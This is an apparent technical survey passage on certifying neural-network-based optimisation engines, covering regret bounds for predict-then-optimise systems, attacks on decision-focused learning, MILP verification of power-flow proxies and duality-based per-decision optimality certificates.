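The objective is the amount by which the rival beats the chosen decision, z*. If the maximum is below zero, z* is the only optimal decision throughout the perturbation set, which certifies it. If the maximum is above zero, the solver returns an input and a rival that beats z* on it, which is a counterexample. If the maximum is zero, there is a tie, and the decision depends on how the engine breaks it. When all the decision variables are binary, one linear constraint can exclude z* by requiring at least one variable to differ. The solver can stop once it knows the sign of the maximum, as *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes of verification problems in general.

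A positive maximum is also the worst-case regret over the set, assuming the engine commits to z* before the input moves to x and the predicted costs at x are correct. The regret at x is the advantage of the best rival over z*. The best rival is the one that makes this difference largest, so the solver can choose x and z together.

If the engine instead works from a misread input x, the user needs a different objective. Let c₀ be the true costs and z* an optimal decision under them. The engine can choose z only if the predicted cost of z is no higher than that of z*, that is, if f(x)ᵀz ≤ f(x)ᵀz*. Maximising c₀ᵀ(z − z*) under that condition gives a sound upper bound on the regret. The bound may be loose, because some decisions that meet the condition have a higher predicted cost than a third decision, so the engine would not choose them.

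All of these problems for integer decisions contain f(x)ᵀz, which multiplies predicted costs by the rival's variables. The solver is choosing both, and a linear constraint cannot contain a product of two variables. If zᵢ is binary, however, the product of zᵢ and the predicted cost cᵢ is either 0 or cᵢ. Linear constraints can express that choice as long as the cost has known limits, lᵢ ≤ cᵢ ≤ uᵢ. A new variable wᵢ replaces the product, with four inequalities:

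- wᵢ ≥ lᵢzᵢ
- wᵢ ≤ uᵢzᵢ
- wᵢ ≥ cᵢ − uᵢ(1 − zᵢ)
- wᵢ ≤ cᵢ − lᵢ(1 − zᵢ)

The first two inequalities force wᵢ = 0 when zᵢ = 0, and the last two force wᵢ = cᵢ when zᵢ = 1. The limits can come from bound propagation through the network, and loose limits weaken the relaxation, as in the ReLU encoding. If zᵢ can take any value in a range, as a generator's output can, the four inequalities only bound the product and no longer determine its exact value. For a linear program, the edge-by-edge queries avoid this problem because they contain no product.

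### Two routes

Suppose that a haulier can send a lorry by route 1 or route 2, and that a small network predicts both costs from a congestion index x, which may lie anywhere between 0 and 1.3:

- Route 1: 3.5 + x
- Route 2: 4.6 + 2.25 max(0, x − 0.9)

Route 1 costs between 3.5 and 4.8, and route 2 costs between 4.6 and 5.5. These ranges overlap, so they prove nothing about which route is cheaper. Taken separately, they allow route 1 to cost 4.8 while route 2 costs 4.6. But no value of x produces that pair:

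| Congestion index | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 1 minus route 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 4.6 | −1.1 |
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 4.6 | −0.2 |
| 1.3 | 4.8 | 5.5 | −0.7 |

The difference is linear between these points, so its maximum is −0.2. This joint bound certifies that route 1 is always at least 0.2 cheaper. A verifier can prove this easily because a linear program finds −0.2 without any splits.

The choice of method also affects the certified margin. If the current index is 0.65, the separate ranges certify route 1 only for changes of less than 0.45, since route 1 could otherwise cost 4.6 or more. In this model the true margin is unlimited, because the cost of route 2 rises faster than that of route 1 once the index passes 0.9. Shared causes are common in practice. For example, a storm slows most roads at once, and treating each road's predicted cost as independent ignores this connection.

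The formulation with a binary rival uses the separate ranges again, as the limits l and u. If the solver drops the whole-number requirement, it can take half of each route as the rival. At x = 1, the inequalities allow this mixture a cost of 4.4, while route 1 costs 4.5, so the rival appears to have an advantage of 0.1. The mixture would really cost about 4.66. Branching on the choice of route removes the error and changes the rival's advantage to −0.2. Two routes could be compared directly, but on a road network with millions of possible routes, this formulation lets the solver search for a rival without listing them all.

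### Near a tie

The decision margin is the smallest value of sₖ/‖δₖ‖, so it falls to zero as any reduced cost sₖ does. If two routes have equal predicted costs, an arbitrarily small change can make either one cheaper. A better verifier could not certify the decision, because robustness fails for every perturbation set that allows such a change.

The regret need not be large, however. Let ĉ be the predicted costs, c the true ones, z′ the engine's choice and z* the best decision under c. The engine chose z′ because ĉᵀz′ ≤ ĉᵀz*, and subtracting this inequality from the regret gives

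cᵀ(z′ − z*) ≤ (c − ĉ)ᵀ(z′ − z*)

The regret is therefore at most the size of the prediction error multiplied by the distance between the two decisions. Small errors can cause large losses only when the decisions are far apart. They may well be, because the solution of a linear program can jump from one corner of the feasible region to another. When two decisions are nearly tied, a user may do better to ask for a regret margin. But the objective, and therefore the regret, may leave out the cost of switching between decisions. Hu gives the example of a power plant schedule that stays feasible after a small forecast error but needs a very different set of plants switched on.

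Tan and colleagues remove the jump by changing the solver's problem. Their engine minimises

ĉᵀz + (γ/2)‖z‖²

in place of ĉᵀz alone. The extra term penalises large decisions. They show that, for a suitable choice of γ, this produces the same decisions as minimising the worst-case cost over all cost vectors within a fixed distance of the prediction, which is a standard form of robust optimisation. (Other robust methods choose that set of costs with conformal prediction.) Completing the square shows that the new decision is the feasible point closest to −ĉ/γ. Moving a target never moves its closest point in a convex set by more than the same distance, so if the predicted costs move by r, the decision moves by at most r/γ.

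Suppose a haulier divides a large load between two routes, and let γ = 1. In the robust plan, route 1's share is one half plus half of its predicted cost advantage, up to a maximum of 1. If the advantage moves from 0.01 in favour of route 1 to 0.01 in favour of route 2, the ordinary linear program moves the whole load, whereas the robust one moves 1% of it. This stability raises the predicted cost. When route 1 is 0.2 cheaper, the robust plan still sends 40% of the load by route 2, which adds 0.08.

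This also suggests a simple certificate. If a verifier proves that the predicted costs stay within distance r of the nominal prediction, the decision stays within r/γ of the nominal decision, even near a tie. This is a weaker guarantee than proving that the decision does not change. Tan and colleagues also require a convex feasible set, which rules out integer decisions such as choosing one route for a single lorry. Those decisions can still jump near a tie.

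Their method is mainly meant to improve training. *Decision-focused learning* trains a predictor on the cost of the decisions it leads to, rather than on prediction error. With an ordinary linear program, that cost is piecewise constant in the prediction, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and cannot guide training. The robust decision has useful gradients, so Tan and colleagues train the predictor through the same robust problem that the engine will solve in use. On transport and portfolio problems, they report the lowest or nearly the lowest decision losses in every setting. The advantage was clearest with few samples, many decision variables or a badly specified model. It remained when they compared the method with an ordinarily trained predictor combined with a robust solver afterwards, which suggests that the joint training itself helped. The reported losses are averages, and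 the study does not certify any individual decision.

### When predictions enter the constraints

Predicted demand or capacity usually appears in the constraints, where an error can make a decision infeasible as well as expensive. The optimum of a linear program lies where some constraints are tight, and if a tight constraint contains a predicted number, any adverse error violates it. For example, a plan to generate exactly the predicted 500 MW falls short if demand exceeds 500 MW. Once committed, such a plan has zero feasibility margin unless the operator has added a reserve.

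Checking whether a reserve is large enough is easier than checking whether the decision is optimal. Because the decision is fixed, each constraint is a linear condition on the network's outputs, and checking it requires no search over alternative decisions. Hu calls the largest perturbation that passes this test the feasibility radius. Within the near-optimality radius, the decision's cost is also close to the lowest possible. Certifying this radius does require a search over alternative decisions, which must satisfy the constraints predicted at the perturbed input. If the costs are known and the predictions appear only as limits on the right-hand side of the constraints, this search contains no products of variables.

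In the engine that Birbil and Chi study, which re-solves when the forecast changes, the predictions are limits of this kind and do not affect the reduced costs. The same constraints stay tight until the solution would violate another one, and until then the decision is a linear function of the input. Because the decision moves a little with every change in the forecast, it is no longer useful to certify that it stays the same. The user can instead check whether the new decision obeys an outside rule, such as their emissions cap.

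In Birbil and Chi's power dispatch, a linear model predicts demand of 500 MW from two indices, one for load and one for the availability of renewables. The two cheapest generators run at their combined capacity of 380 MW, and a third supplies the other 120 MW. Emissions are 409 tonnes against a cap of 428.5. Only the third generator responds to small changes in demand, and it emits 0.55 tonnes per MWh, so the dispatch reaches the cap when predicted demand rises by about 35 MW. Under the normal distribution they assume for forecast errors, the probability of this is 2.3%.

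The same coefficients give a worst-case margin. Emissions rise by 66 tonnes per unit of the load index and fall by 22 tonnes per unit of the renewables index. If each index can be wrong by up to r, emissions rise by at most 88r tonnes, so the cap holds for every r up to 0.22. This is a full certificate, but the engine it covers has no neural network.

The calculation assumes that the third generator covers all of the extra demand. Birbil and Chi also consider a case in which it has little spare capacity and a cleaner generator soon takes over. Their formula still gives a violation rate of 2.3%, but the true rate is 0.8%. The formula overestimates the rate here, but it would underestimate it if the next generator were dirtier. They also explain that the formula fails if the predictor is nonlinear or if the predictions enter the costs, which rules out its use in most engines with neural networks.

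### Attacks on decision-focused learning

A predictor trained on decision quality can reach good decisions through inaccurate costs, because every cost vector in the right cone leads to the same decision. Farhat (2023), in *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, tested whether such predictors are easy to attack. The study compared eleven methods, of which ten were decision-focused and one was an ordinary two-stage baseline trained on prediction error. It used three problems:

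- finding the cheapest path across a map from the game Warcraft, with costs that a convolutional network predicts from the image
- choosing a portfolio from synthetic asset returns
- filling a knapsack with half-hour slots of the Irish electricity market, whose values a linear model predicts from features such as the weather

Both attacks shift every input feature by a fixed amount, 0.01, 0.1 or 0.15, in the direction given by the gradient. The first is designed to increase the prediction error and the second to increase the regret. Since the true regret has no useful gradient, the second attack uses the gradient of the smooth approximation that each method used in training. The baseline has no such approximation, so it was tested only against the first attack.

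On the knapsack problem, the models with the lowest regret before the attack held up best against attacks on prediction error and worst against attacks on regret. The models with high initial regret showed the opposite pattern. All of the models predicted the knapsack values poorly, even those that made good decisions. On the other two problems, prediction errors were low and most models withstood both attacks. Farhat hypothesises that a model is robust when it finds the best decision while keeping its predictions close to the true costs.

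One explanation is that an attack on prediction error can change the predicted costs a lot without leaving the optimality cone, while an attack on regret pushes them towards its boundary. The evidence is thin, though. Regret has less room to rise in a model that already decides badly, and the model's training approximation may also be a poor guide for the attacker, so the regret attack was probably not equally strong against every method. Each attack took a single gradient step, and a stronger one might have broken models that looked robust. Two of the methods were too slow to run on the Warcraft maps.

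No later study appears to have repeated this comparison with stronger attacks. Work since then has mostly tried to build better decision systems. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) compares adding robustness to the predictions with adding it to the optimisation. Feeding worst-case predictions to an unchanged solver does not inherently protect the decision, because the solver's output is as prone to jumps as before. Making the optimisation robust smooths the problem, and the paper proves that this lowers the expected training loss under certain conditions. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) notes that earlier methods minimise average regret, and instead trains on the average over the worst cases. Its system still solves an ordinary problem with a single prediction, so it runs no slower.

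To handle corrupted training data, Zhang and colleagues estimate how each training example shifts the reduced costs, and hence the distance to the edge of the cone, then give less weight to the harmful examples. This lowered regret on random linear programs and shortest-path problems, but it requires a small set of clean data. *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints* (2025) provides a training method for engines that predict constraints. All of these methods aim to make bad decisions rarer or less severe, but they do not prove that none exists in a given set.

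### The missing end-to-end certificate

A full certificate would cover the whole chain, from the network's input to the solver's decision, for every input in the perturbation set. The preprints returned by the obvious search terms include no example for a predict-then-optimise engine with a neural network, although journals or industrial reports may contain one. Birbil and Chi come closest, but their result is a probability and applies to engines that are linear throughout. Work on optimisation proxies is further ahead, and *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) cites several studies that verify the proxies' worst-case performance.

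The mathematics does not rule out such a certificate. The search for a rival needs only the ReLU encoding, binary variables for the rival and the four inequalities for each product. Nobody seems to have measured how long this search takes on an engine of realistic size, where the solver may have to branch on both the network's unstable ReLUs and the rival's choices in the same search tree. Linear programs look more tractable because each edge is a separate query with no binary variables for a rival.

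Certification is easiest when the engine's network predicts a single number. A verifier can find the exact range of outputs from a small demand-forecasting network. If the upper limit of that range were 530 MW in Birbil and Chi's example, the dispatch would stay under its emissions cap for every permitted input. Treating the forecast as a range loses no precision, because there is no second prediction that could vary with it.

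## If the network replaces the solver, how bad can its answer be?

An optimisation proxy is easier to verify than a predict-then-optimise engine, because the network's output, after any repair, is the decision. Users want to know how badly that decision can violate a constraint, and how far its objective value can exceed the minimum, over a whole set of inputs.

Most research on these questions uses optimal power flow, the dispatch problem introduced earlier. A grid consists of *buses*, where generators and customers connect, and the lines between them. Power spreads over every available path according to the lines' electrical properties, so an operator cannot send it down a chosen line, and running the cheapest generators at full output may overload one. The full version, AC optimal power flow, includes the voltage at every bus and is nonlinear. The DC version treats voltage magnitudes as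 constant, which makes the line flows linear in the generator outputs and turns the problem into a linear program.

Suppose a grid has two generators, A and B. A can produce up to 100 MW at $10 per MWh, and B costs $30 per MWh. Demand lies between 80 and 120 MW. The best plan uses A alone up to 100 MW and adds B above that. A proxy, however, has learned to give A 90% of the demand and B the rest.

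| Demand | Proxy's output from A and B | Proxy's cost per hour | Lowest cost per hour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 MW | 72 and 8 MW | $960 | $800 | $160 |
| 100 MW | 90 and 10 MW | $1,200 | $1,000 | $200 |
| 120 MW | 108 and 12 MW | $1,440 | $1,600 | −$160 |

The worst violation is 8 MW, at a demand of 120 MW. The proxy's decision also appears to cost less than the optimum there, because it assigns A more cheap power than A can supply. An optimality gap therefore means little unless the decision is feasible. If a repair layer caps A at 100 MW and gives B the remainder, the violation disappears, and the worst gap is $200 per hour. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) includes such layers in its definition of a proxy, but the first proxies with proved worst cases did not enforce their generator and line limits.

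### The worst violation

In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) computed provable worst cases for DC power-flow proxies, which they say had not been done before. Their networks had three hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, and each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. The generator and line limits are linear in the network's inputs and outputs, so only the ReLUs need a mixed-integer encoding for a MILP solver to find the worst violation. The table compares that violation with the worst one among 100,000 sampled inputs. Both figures are in MW and averaged over five networks per grid.

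| Grid | Generator limits, samples | Generator limits, solver | Line limits, samples | Line limits, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 118 buses | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 300 buses | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

On the 118-bus grid, the worst line overload was 33 times as large as any found by sampling, although the networks' mean prediction error was only 0.31%. The worst cases lay at the edges of the permitted load range, which helps to explain why sampling missed them. Random samples of 99 loads almost never put many of them at an extreme together. The pattern also suggests that training a proxy on a wider range than it will face in use would reduce the worst cases. When the team narrowed the range from 60–100% to 68–92% without retraining, every worst case on three of the grids fell to less than a fifth of its original size.

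The solver's figures are not quite guarantees, however, because Venzke and colleagues shrank the problem by fixing the state of every ReLU that was always active or always inactive in their 100,000 samples. These were more than half of the ReLUs. Some may still change state elsewhere in the set, so the true worst cases could be higher. Bound propagation, unlike sampling, can prove that a ReLU is stable.

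A large grid has hundreds of limits, and checking each one separately takes hundreds of queries. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models* (2023) avoids this by adding ReLU layers that calculate the largest violation, so a verifier can bound it in a single run. This works because ReLUs can express a maximum exactly: max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b).

### Two formulations of the worst gap

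The worst optimality gap is harder to compute because it depends on the lowest achievable cost, which is itself the result of an optimisation. Let f(x) be the proxy's decision for input x and c(x, y) the cost of decision y. Written out in full, the problem has two levels:

maximise c(x, f(x)) − c(x, y) over permitted inputs x, where y is a cheapest feasible decision for x

The requirement "y is cheapest" can't be written directly as a constraint in a MILP solver. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis, 2021) follows Venzke's team in replacing this requirement with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. For a linear program, a decision satisfies these conditions exactly when it is optimal. The conditions give each constraint a price, which is the saving from relaxing it by one unit, and require every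 inequality either to be tight or to have a price of zero. In the example, A has 10 MW to spare at a demand of 90 MW, so the price of its limit is zero. At 120 MW the limit is tight and its price is $20, the saving from replacing one megawatt from B with one from A.

Each either-or condition needs a binary variable r and a large constant M:

- slack ≤ M·r
- price ≤ M·(1 − r)

When r = 0 the constraint is tight, and when r = 1 its price is zero. The constant M must be at least as large as any slack or price that can occur. If the constant for A's price were only 15, the solver would silently exclude every demand above 100 MW, where the price is $20. Venzke and colleagues set their constants to 100,000 and confirmed after each solve that none was binding. That check covers only the solution the solver returned. With a constant of 15, the solver could return the demand of 100 MW, where a price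 of zero is also valid, and the check would pass even though the solver had excluded every higher demand.

Chen and colleagues drop the KKT conditions and let the solver choose any feasible y:

maximise c(x, f(x)) − c(x, y) over permitted inputs x and feasible decisions y

This compact formulation has the same maximum. To see why, fix x. The proxy's cost c(x, f(x)) does not depend on y, so the difference is largest when c(x, y) is smallest:

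max over y of [c(x, f(x)) − c(x, y)] = c(x, f(x)) − min over y of c(x, y)

The right-hand side is the optimality gap at x. Since the two sides agree for every x, their maxima over x agree too.

A rival that is not the cheapest still gives a valid lower bound on the worst gap. At a demand of 100 MW, the solver might first try a rival that takes 95 MW from A and 5 MW from B. This rival costs $1,100, which proves that the worst gap is at least $100. A rival that takes all 100 MW from A raises the bound to $200.

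The compact formulation contains no prices, so it needs no constants to limit them. It also has far fewer binary variables. For a grid with 1,354 buses, 1,353 binary variables remained after the solver's initial simplification, compared with 7,281 in the two-level version. The compact formulation also applies to integer decisions, for which the KKT conditions do not identify the optimum.

The shortcut works only because an alternative solution with a lower objective value makes the gap larger. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem without this property. Its network decides which power lines to switch off to reduce the risk of wildfires, and the operator then adjusts the generators so that as few customers as possible lose power. The worst case is the largest loss of power that remains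 after the operator's best response. The shortcut would fail here because a solver maximising the loss over all feasible responses would choose one that needlessly cuts customers off.

They therefore replace the operator's minimisation with its *dual*, a maximisation that has the same optimal value when the problem is convex. To make it convex, they relax the AC equations, which can only reduce the calculated loss. They then search for a local maximum. The loss they find is a lower bound on the worst loss, so the true worst case may be higher. This bound was always higher than the worst loss found by random sampling.

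### What the solver found and what it proved

Chen and colleagues tested both formulations on DC power-flow proxies for four grids. The repair layer clamps each generator's output to its range, and a second layer then shifts all the outputs by the same amount, within those ranges, until they add up to the total demand. A clamp is equivalent to two ReLUs, so both layers fit into the MILP. The line limits are soft, so an overload adds a penalty to the cost instead of making the decision infeasible. The dollar gaps therefore combine generation costs and penalties.

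In the perturbation set, all loads scale together by up to u in either direction, and each load also varies separately by up to 5%. The team ran Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver, on 16 threads with a six-hour limit. The table gives the compact formulation's results for some of the sets, including the better of two starting points for the search.

| Grid | Common change in load, u | Largest gap found | Proved limit | Time |
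|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 20% | $3,837 | same | 0.5 s |
| 118 buses | 20% | $69,109 | same | 59 s |
| 300 buses | 2% | $572,464 | same | 421 s |
| 300 buses | 5% | $651,164 | same | 10,508 s |
| 300 buses | 10% | $596,984 | $3.82 million | 6 h limit |
| 300 buses | 20% | $582,808 | $9.29 million | 6 h limit |
| 1,354 buses | 0% | $380,758 | $26.00 million | 6 h limit |
| 1,354 buses | 20% | $578,732 | $235.79 million | 6 h limit |

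Each figure is an average over five runs with different random seeds. The averages are still valid bounds, because the average of the upper limits cannot be below the lowest one, and the average of the gaps found cannot be above the largest one.

The two-level version took 1,303 seconds on the 300-bus grid at 2% and 17,585 seconds at 5%, so the compact version was 3.1 and 1.7 times as fast, respectively. Neither version finished any case on the 1,354-bus grid, even when the common change was zero and only the 5% variations remained. Chen and colleagues attribute the timeouts mainly to weak linear relaxations.

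The worst gaps reported for the 300-bus grid appear contradictory, falling from $651,164 for the 5% demand set to $596,984 for the 10% set and $582,808 for the 20% set. Every demand in the 5% set is also in the two larger sets, so the worst gap cannot fall as the set grows. The study trained its proxies on one fixed load range, from 80% to 120%, and varied only the set used in verification, so a change of proxy does not seem to explain the drop. A separate gradient attack also returned exactly the same value at 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, which is consistent with an unchanged network.

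The true worst gap at 10% and 20% is therefore at least $651,164. The searches in these larger sets missed an input that the solver had already found in the 5% set. Starting the 10% search from the 5% solution would have corrected the figure.

An operator who took $596,984 as the worst case at 10% and set aside $600,000 would be at least $51,000 short of the true worst case. Only the proved limit of $3.82 million is guaranteed to cover it.

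The proved limit may still be too high to be useful. On the 1,354-bus grid at 20%, it is about 400 times the largest gap found, and the results do not show where between the two the true worst gap lies. The cases that the solver finished do not settle this, because the gradient attack's accuracy varied widely among them. On the 300-bus grid at 2%, the attack came within 0.1% of the true worst gap. On the 118-bus grid at 10%, it found a gap of $5,449, less than a twelfth of the true figure of $68,556.

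The attack is still a useful starting point for the solver. On the 1,354-bus grid at 20%, the solver found a gap of $359,722 after searching for six hours from the reference loads, whereas the attack found one of $571,253 in 76 seconds. When the solver started from the attack's result, it found the gap of $578,732 shown in the table.

Chen and colleagues also verified a proxy for the knapsack problem, in which the engine picks the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The network scores each item, and a repair step adds items in order of score until the knapsack is full. The decisions are integers, so the two-level version has no KKT reformulation, but the compact version still works. The capacity and the value of every item vary within the sets.

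| Items | Change of up to 5% | Change of up to 10% | Change of up to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 s | 0.4 s | 0.7 s |
| 50 | 117 s | 643 s | unfinished, 142% |
| 80 | 5,998 s | unfinished, 230% | unfinished, 1,350% |

The percentages the study labels "gap" appear to measure the distance between the solver's own two bounds, not how much value the proxy loses, because every finished case scores zero. On this reading, the proved limit for 80 items at 20% was about 14.5 times the largest loss found. Sorting is one likely reason why such small problems are hard. The encoding needs a binary variable for every combination of item and position, which makes 6,400 for 80 items, not counting any for the ReLUs.

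### AC power flow

The DC model leaves out voltage limits and *reactive power*, which helps maintain voltages but delivers no net energy. A verifier for the AC problem has to bound products of voltages and currents, which a MILP cannot represent exactly. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) compare two kinds of proxy that handle the AC equations differently.

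A *power network* predicts the generators' settings, and a conventional program then calculates the voltages and flows in the rest of the grid. This guarantees that supply matches demand. However, the program iterates until it converges, which bound propagation cannot handle, so the verifier can check only the generators' settings. A *voltage network* predicts the voltage at every bus. Fixed formulas then give the currents and the power, which lets a verifier bound the violations of generator, voltage and line limits.

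A voltage network does not guarantee that supply matches demand. On the largest grid, with 793 buses, the ordinary voltage network matched active power to within about 1% across the system, but at individual loads the match averaged only 89.5%. Giraud and colleagues do not report a verified worst case for this mismatch. They say they verified "all operational constraints", but this covers only the other limits, and by "verified" they mean that they computed a bound on the violation, and that bound is usually above zero.

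Each bound comes from a binary search over thresholds with α,β-CROWN, in which a timeout counts as a failure to prove the threshold. The final bound is sound, but it may be far above the true worst case because the whole search has only 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the others.

Other work on AC power flow searches for errors without trying to prove a bound on them. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (2026) includes the AC equations in its search for inputs where the network predicts that a limit holds but the true solution violates it by at least a chosen amount. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) studies a network that predicts the state of the grid after a line fails. It proves a bound on how strongly the network's output can respond to its input, then uses the bound to certify conditions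 on the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a benchmark on worst-case AC violations in the annual verifier competition.

None of these studies addresses the optimality gap, and no later work seems to have resolved the cases that Chen's team left open on the 300-bus and 1,354-bus grids.

### Training against the worst case

A proxy with a poor worst case needs better training or a smaller perturbation set. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis add a term to the training loss that penalises violations of the KKT conditions. This term can be computed without knowing the optimum, so the training data can include many demand levels for which nobody has solved the optimisation problem.

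This reduced the worst generator violation, as computed by the MILP, from 365 to 133 MW on a 39-bus grid, from 572 to 209 MW on 118 buses and from 1,725 to 696 MW on 162 buses. The worst optimality gap fell from 10% to 9% and from 13% to 7% on the two smaller grids but rose from 58% to 69% on the 162-bus grid, although the paper's text reports an improvement on all three. The neural networks had only 20 ReLUs per layer in the part that predicts generation, which may be why the solver could finish the 162-bus problem. Venzke's team could not finish that problem within three hours.

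Penalising violations only at sampled demands gives no guarantee for the demands between them. Giraud and colleagues instead penalise a proved limit on the worst violation over the whole input set. They calculate this limit during training with CROWN, whose bounds are differentiable, so training can adjust the network's weights to lower it.

Training introduces the penalties in stages. The voltage network trains without them for the first 50 of 1,000 passes through the data. Penalties on voltages and currents follow, and penalties on generator outputs start after pass 300. The order matters because power is a product of voltage and current, and the verifier relaxes each product with the four inequalities introduced earlier for predicted costs. Tighter limits on voltage and current make those relaxations tighter.

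The table compares ordinary voltage networks with those trained in this way. Violations are in *per unit*, meaning multiples of a reference value such as the nominal voltage. Each cell lists the ordinary network's result first.

| Grid | Voltage, worst of 5,000 tests | Voltage, proved limit | Line flow, proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 → 0.00 | 3.44 → 0.13 | 10.96 → 0.00 |
| 118 buses | 0.03 → 0.02 | 1.32 → 0.38 | 8.25 → 0.61 |
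| 300 buses | 0.13 → 0.08 | 2.73 → 0.37 | 5.28 → 0.71 |
| 793 buses | 0.01 → 0.05 | 53.0 → 0.35 | 38.33 → 2.12 |

On the 57-bus grid, the new training produced a certificate that no permitted demand overloads a line. On the 118-bus grid, a power network trained against the worst case has a similar certificate for its generator voltages. The other proved limits on violations are much lower than before but still large. Giraud and colleagues concede that a voltage violation of 0.35 may be too high for widespread use. For generator outputs, the proved limit on the 793-bus grid fell from 3,820 to 4.66. They are less concerned about these violations because an operator can clamp a generator to its range but cannot set a line flow directly.

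The fall in the proven bound from 53.0 to 0.35 probably overstates how much safer the network became. A violation of 53 times the nominal voltage is more likely to reflect loose bounds than anything the network would output, and the worst violation in the tests rose from 0.01 to 0.05. Some of the improvement must therefore come from weights that are easier to bound. The lower bound is still useful, because a user can rely only on what the verifier proves.

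Results on smaller input sets also suggest that the bounds are loose. For the power networks, nearly all proved violations fell to almost zero, with at most 5% of the original limit remaining. The voltage networks kept large proved violations even on very small sets, which the study attributes to the nonlinear formulas that link the predicted voltages to the quantities it checks.

The new training's effect on training time and accuracy varies by network. For the 793-bus voltage network, training took 28 hours instead of 20, and the average match at individual loads fell from 89.5% to 84.9% for active power and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive power. The generation cost was closer to the optimum than before on that grid but further from it on the 300-bus grid. For the power networks, training took about as long as before, and cost accuracy did not change.

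The penalty also averages the proved violations over all components, so a few can remain large. On the 118-bus grid, the proved violation was below 0.5% of capacity for more than 70% of the generator limits, but it was 10.83% for one generator. An operator who cares about the worst violation would need a penalty on the maximum.

*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* argues against using worst-case verification to decide which proxies to adopt. It calls such screening "overly pessimistic", because proxies with average gaps below 1% can have worst cases that are orders of magnitude larger. The screening is also computationally demanding. The paper instead proposes checking each decision as the proxy makes it, with a conventional solver in reserve. An operator with no time to run that solver would still need to know the worst case in advance.

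## Can the engine certify each decision as it makes it?

An engine can bound the optimality gap of each answer after the proxy produces it, instead of bounding the proxy's worst answer in advance. The gap depends on the lowest achievable cost, which the proxy is used to avoid computing. But a lower bound on that cost is enough to bound the gap, and duality theory provides one with little computation.

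### A lower limit from any price

Suppose demand is 10 units. Plant 1 can produce up to 6 units at a cost of 2 each, and plant 2 up to 10 units at 5 each. The best plan runs plant 1 at full output and takes the other 4 units from plant 2, for a total cost of 32. If a proxy takes 5 units from each plant, the cost is 35, so its true gap is 3. The engine has to bound this gap without access to the optimal cost of 32.

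Imagine that both plants sell their output at the same price λ. Any plan that meets a demand of d earns λd, and its cost is that revenue minus the plants' profits. Plant 1 makes λ − 2 on each of at most 6 units, and plant 2 makes λ − 5 on each of at most 10. This caps the profits and so puts a floor under the cost:

cost ≥ λd − 6 max(0, λ − 2) − 10 max(0, λ − 5)

The inequality holds for every feasible plan and every price, including a badly chosen one. For a demand of 10:

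| Price λ | Revenue | Highest possible profit | Proved lower limit on cost | Proved gap of the proxy's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 6 | 24 | 11 |
| 4 | 40 | 12 | 28 | 7 |
| 5 | 50 | 18 | 32 | 3 |
| 6 | 60 | 34 | 26 | 9 |

Finding the price with the highest limit is the *dual problem*. *Weak duality* means that no price can give a limit above the cost of a feasible plan. In a linear program, the best price gives a limit equal to the lowest cost, as 5 does here. A price of 4 gives a valid but weaker guarantee, that the proxy's plan is within 7 of the optimum. A neural network can supply the price because its errors weaken the certificate without making it false. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026) defines a *δ-optimality certificate* as a feasible plan and a feasible dual solution whose values differ by at most δ. The proxy's plan and the price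 of 5 form one with δ = 3.

The same price works for other inputs. Demand appears in the formula only in the term λd, so a price of 5 gives a proven limit of 5d − 18 for every demand d. The limit is exact for demands from 6 to 16 and loose below 6. At a demand of 4, for example, the limit is 2, while the lowest cost is 8. Reusing prices is also practical outside power systems. *Certified-Gap Dual-Price Policies for Real-Time Truckload Bid Acceptance with Relocating, Clock-Constrained Resources* (2026) describes a haulage policy that sets prices for weeks of operations with one offline solve. The prices need refitting when the pattern of arriving requests changes.

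The proxy's plan does not carry over in this way. If actual demand is 12, the lower limit rises to 42, but 5 units from each plant leave customers 2 units short. A rule that adjusts the plan to demand can carry over. If plant 1 produces 5 units and plant 2 covers the rest, the cost is 5d − 15, which is 3 above the lower limit for every demand from 5 to 15. This constant gap gives a robustness certificate for a regret limit of 3 over that range, and it requires no search.

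### Repairing the plan

The proof also needs a feasible plan. If the proxy took 5 units from plant 1 and only 4 from plant 2, its cost would be 30, which is below the proved lower limit of 32.

Repair layers prevent this. The one that Chen's team verified changes every generator's output by the same amount, whereas the one Van Hentenryck describes changes each generator's output by the same fraction of its remaining range. To illustrate Van Hentenryck's version, suppose the network predicts 4 units from generator 1 and none from generator 2, which is 6 units short of demand. The generators have 2 and 10 units of unused capacity, so each raises its output by half of its unused capacity, to 5 units. If the predicted total is too high, the layer lowers every generator's output towards its minimum instead.

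A second layer handles reserves, the spare capacity a grid needs in case a large generator fails. It shifts output from generators whose production is reducing the reserve they could offer to generators that can produce more without reducing theirs. Together, the two layers find a feasible plan whenever one exists, provided line limits are soft.

Partial repair is much less reliable on large grids. Van Hentenryck reports tests on a 9,241-bus grid with networks trained directly on the cost of their decisions. A network without repair balanced supply and demand in none of the test cases, while one that takes a fixed number of gradient steps towards feasibility did so in 25%. The partially repaired network had a mean optimality gap of 0.93%, including penalties for violations, compared with 0.29% for the network with full repair.

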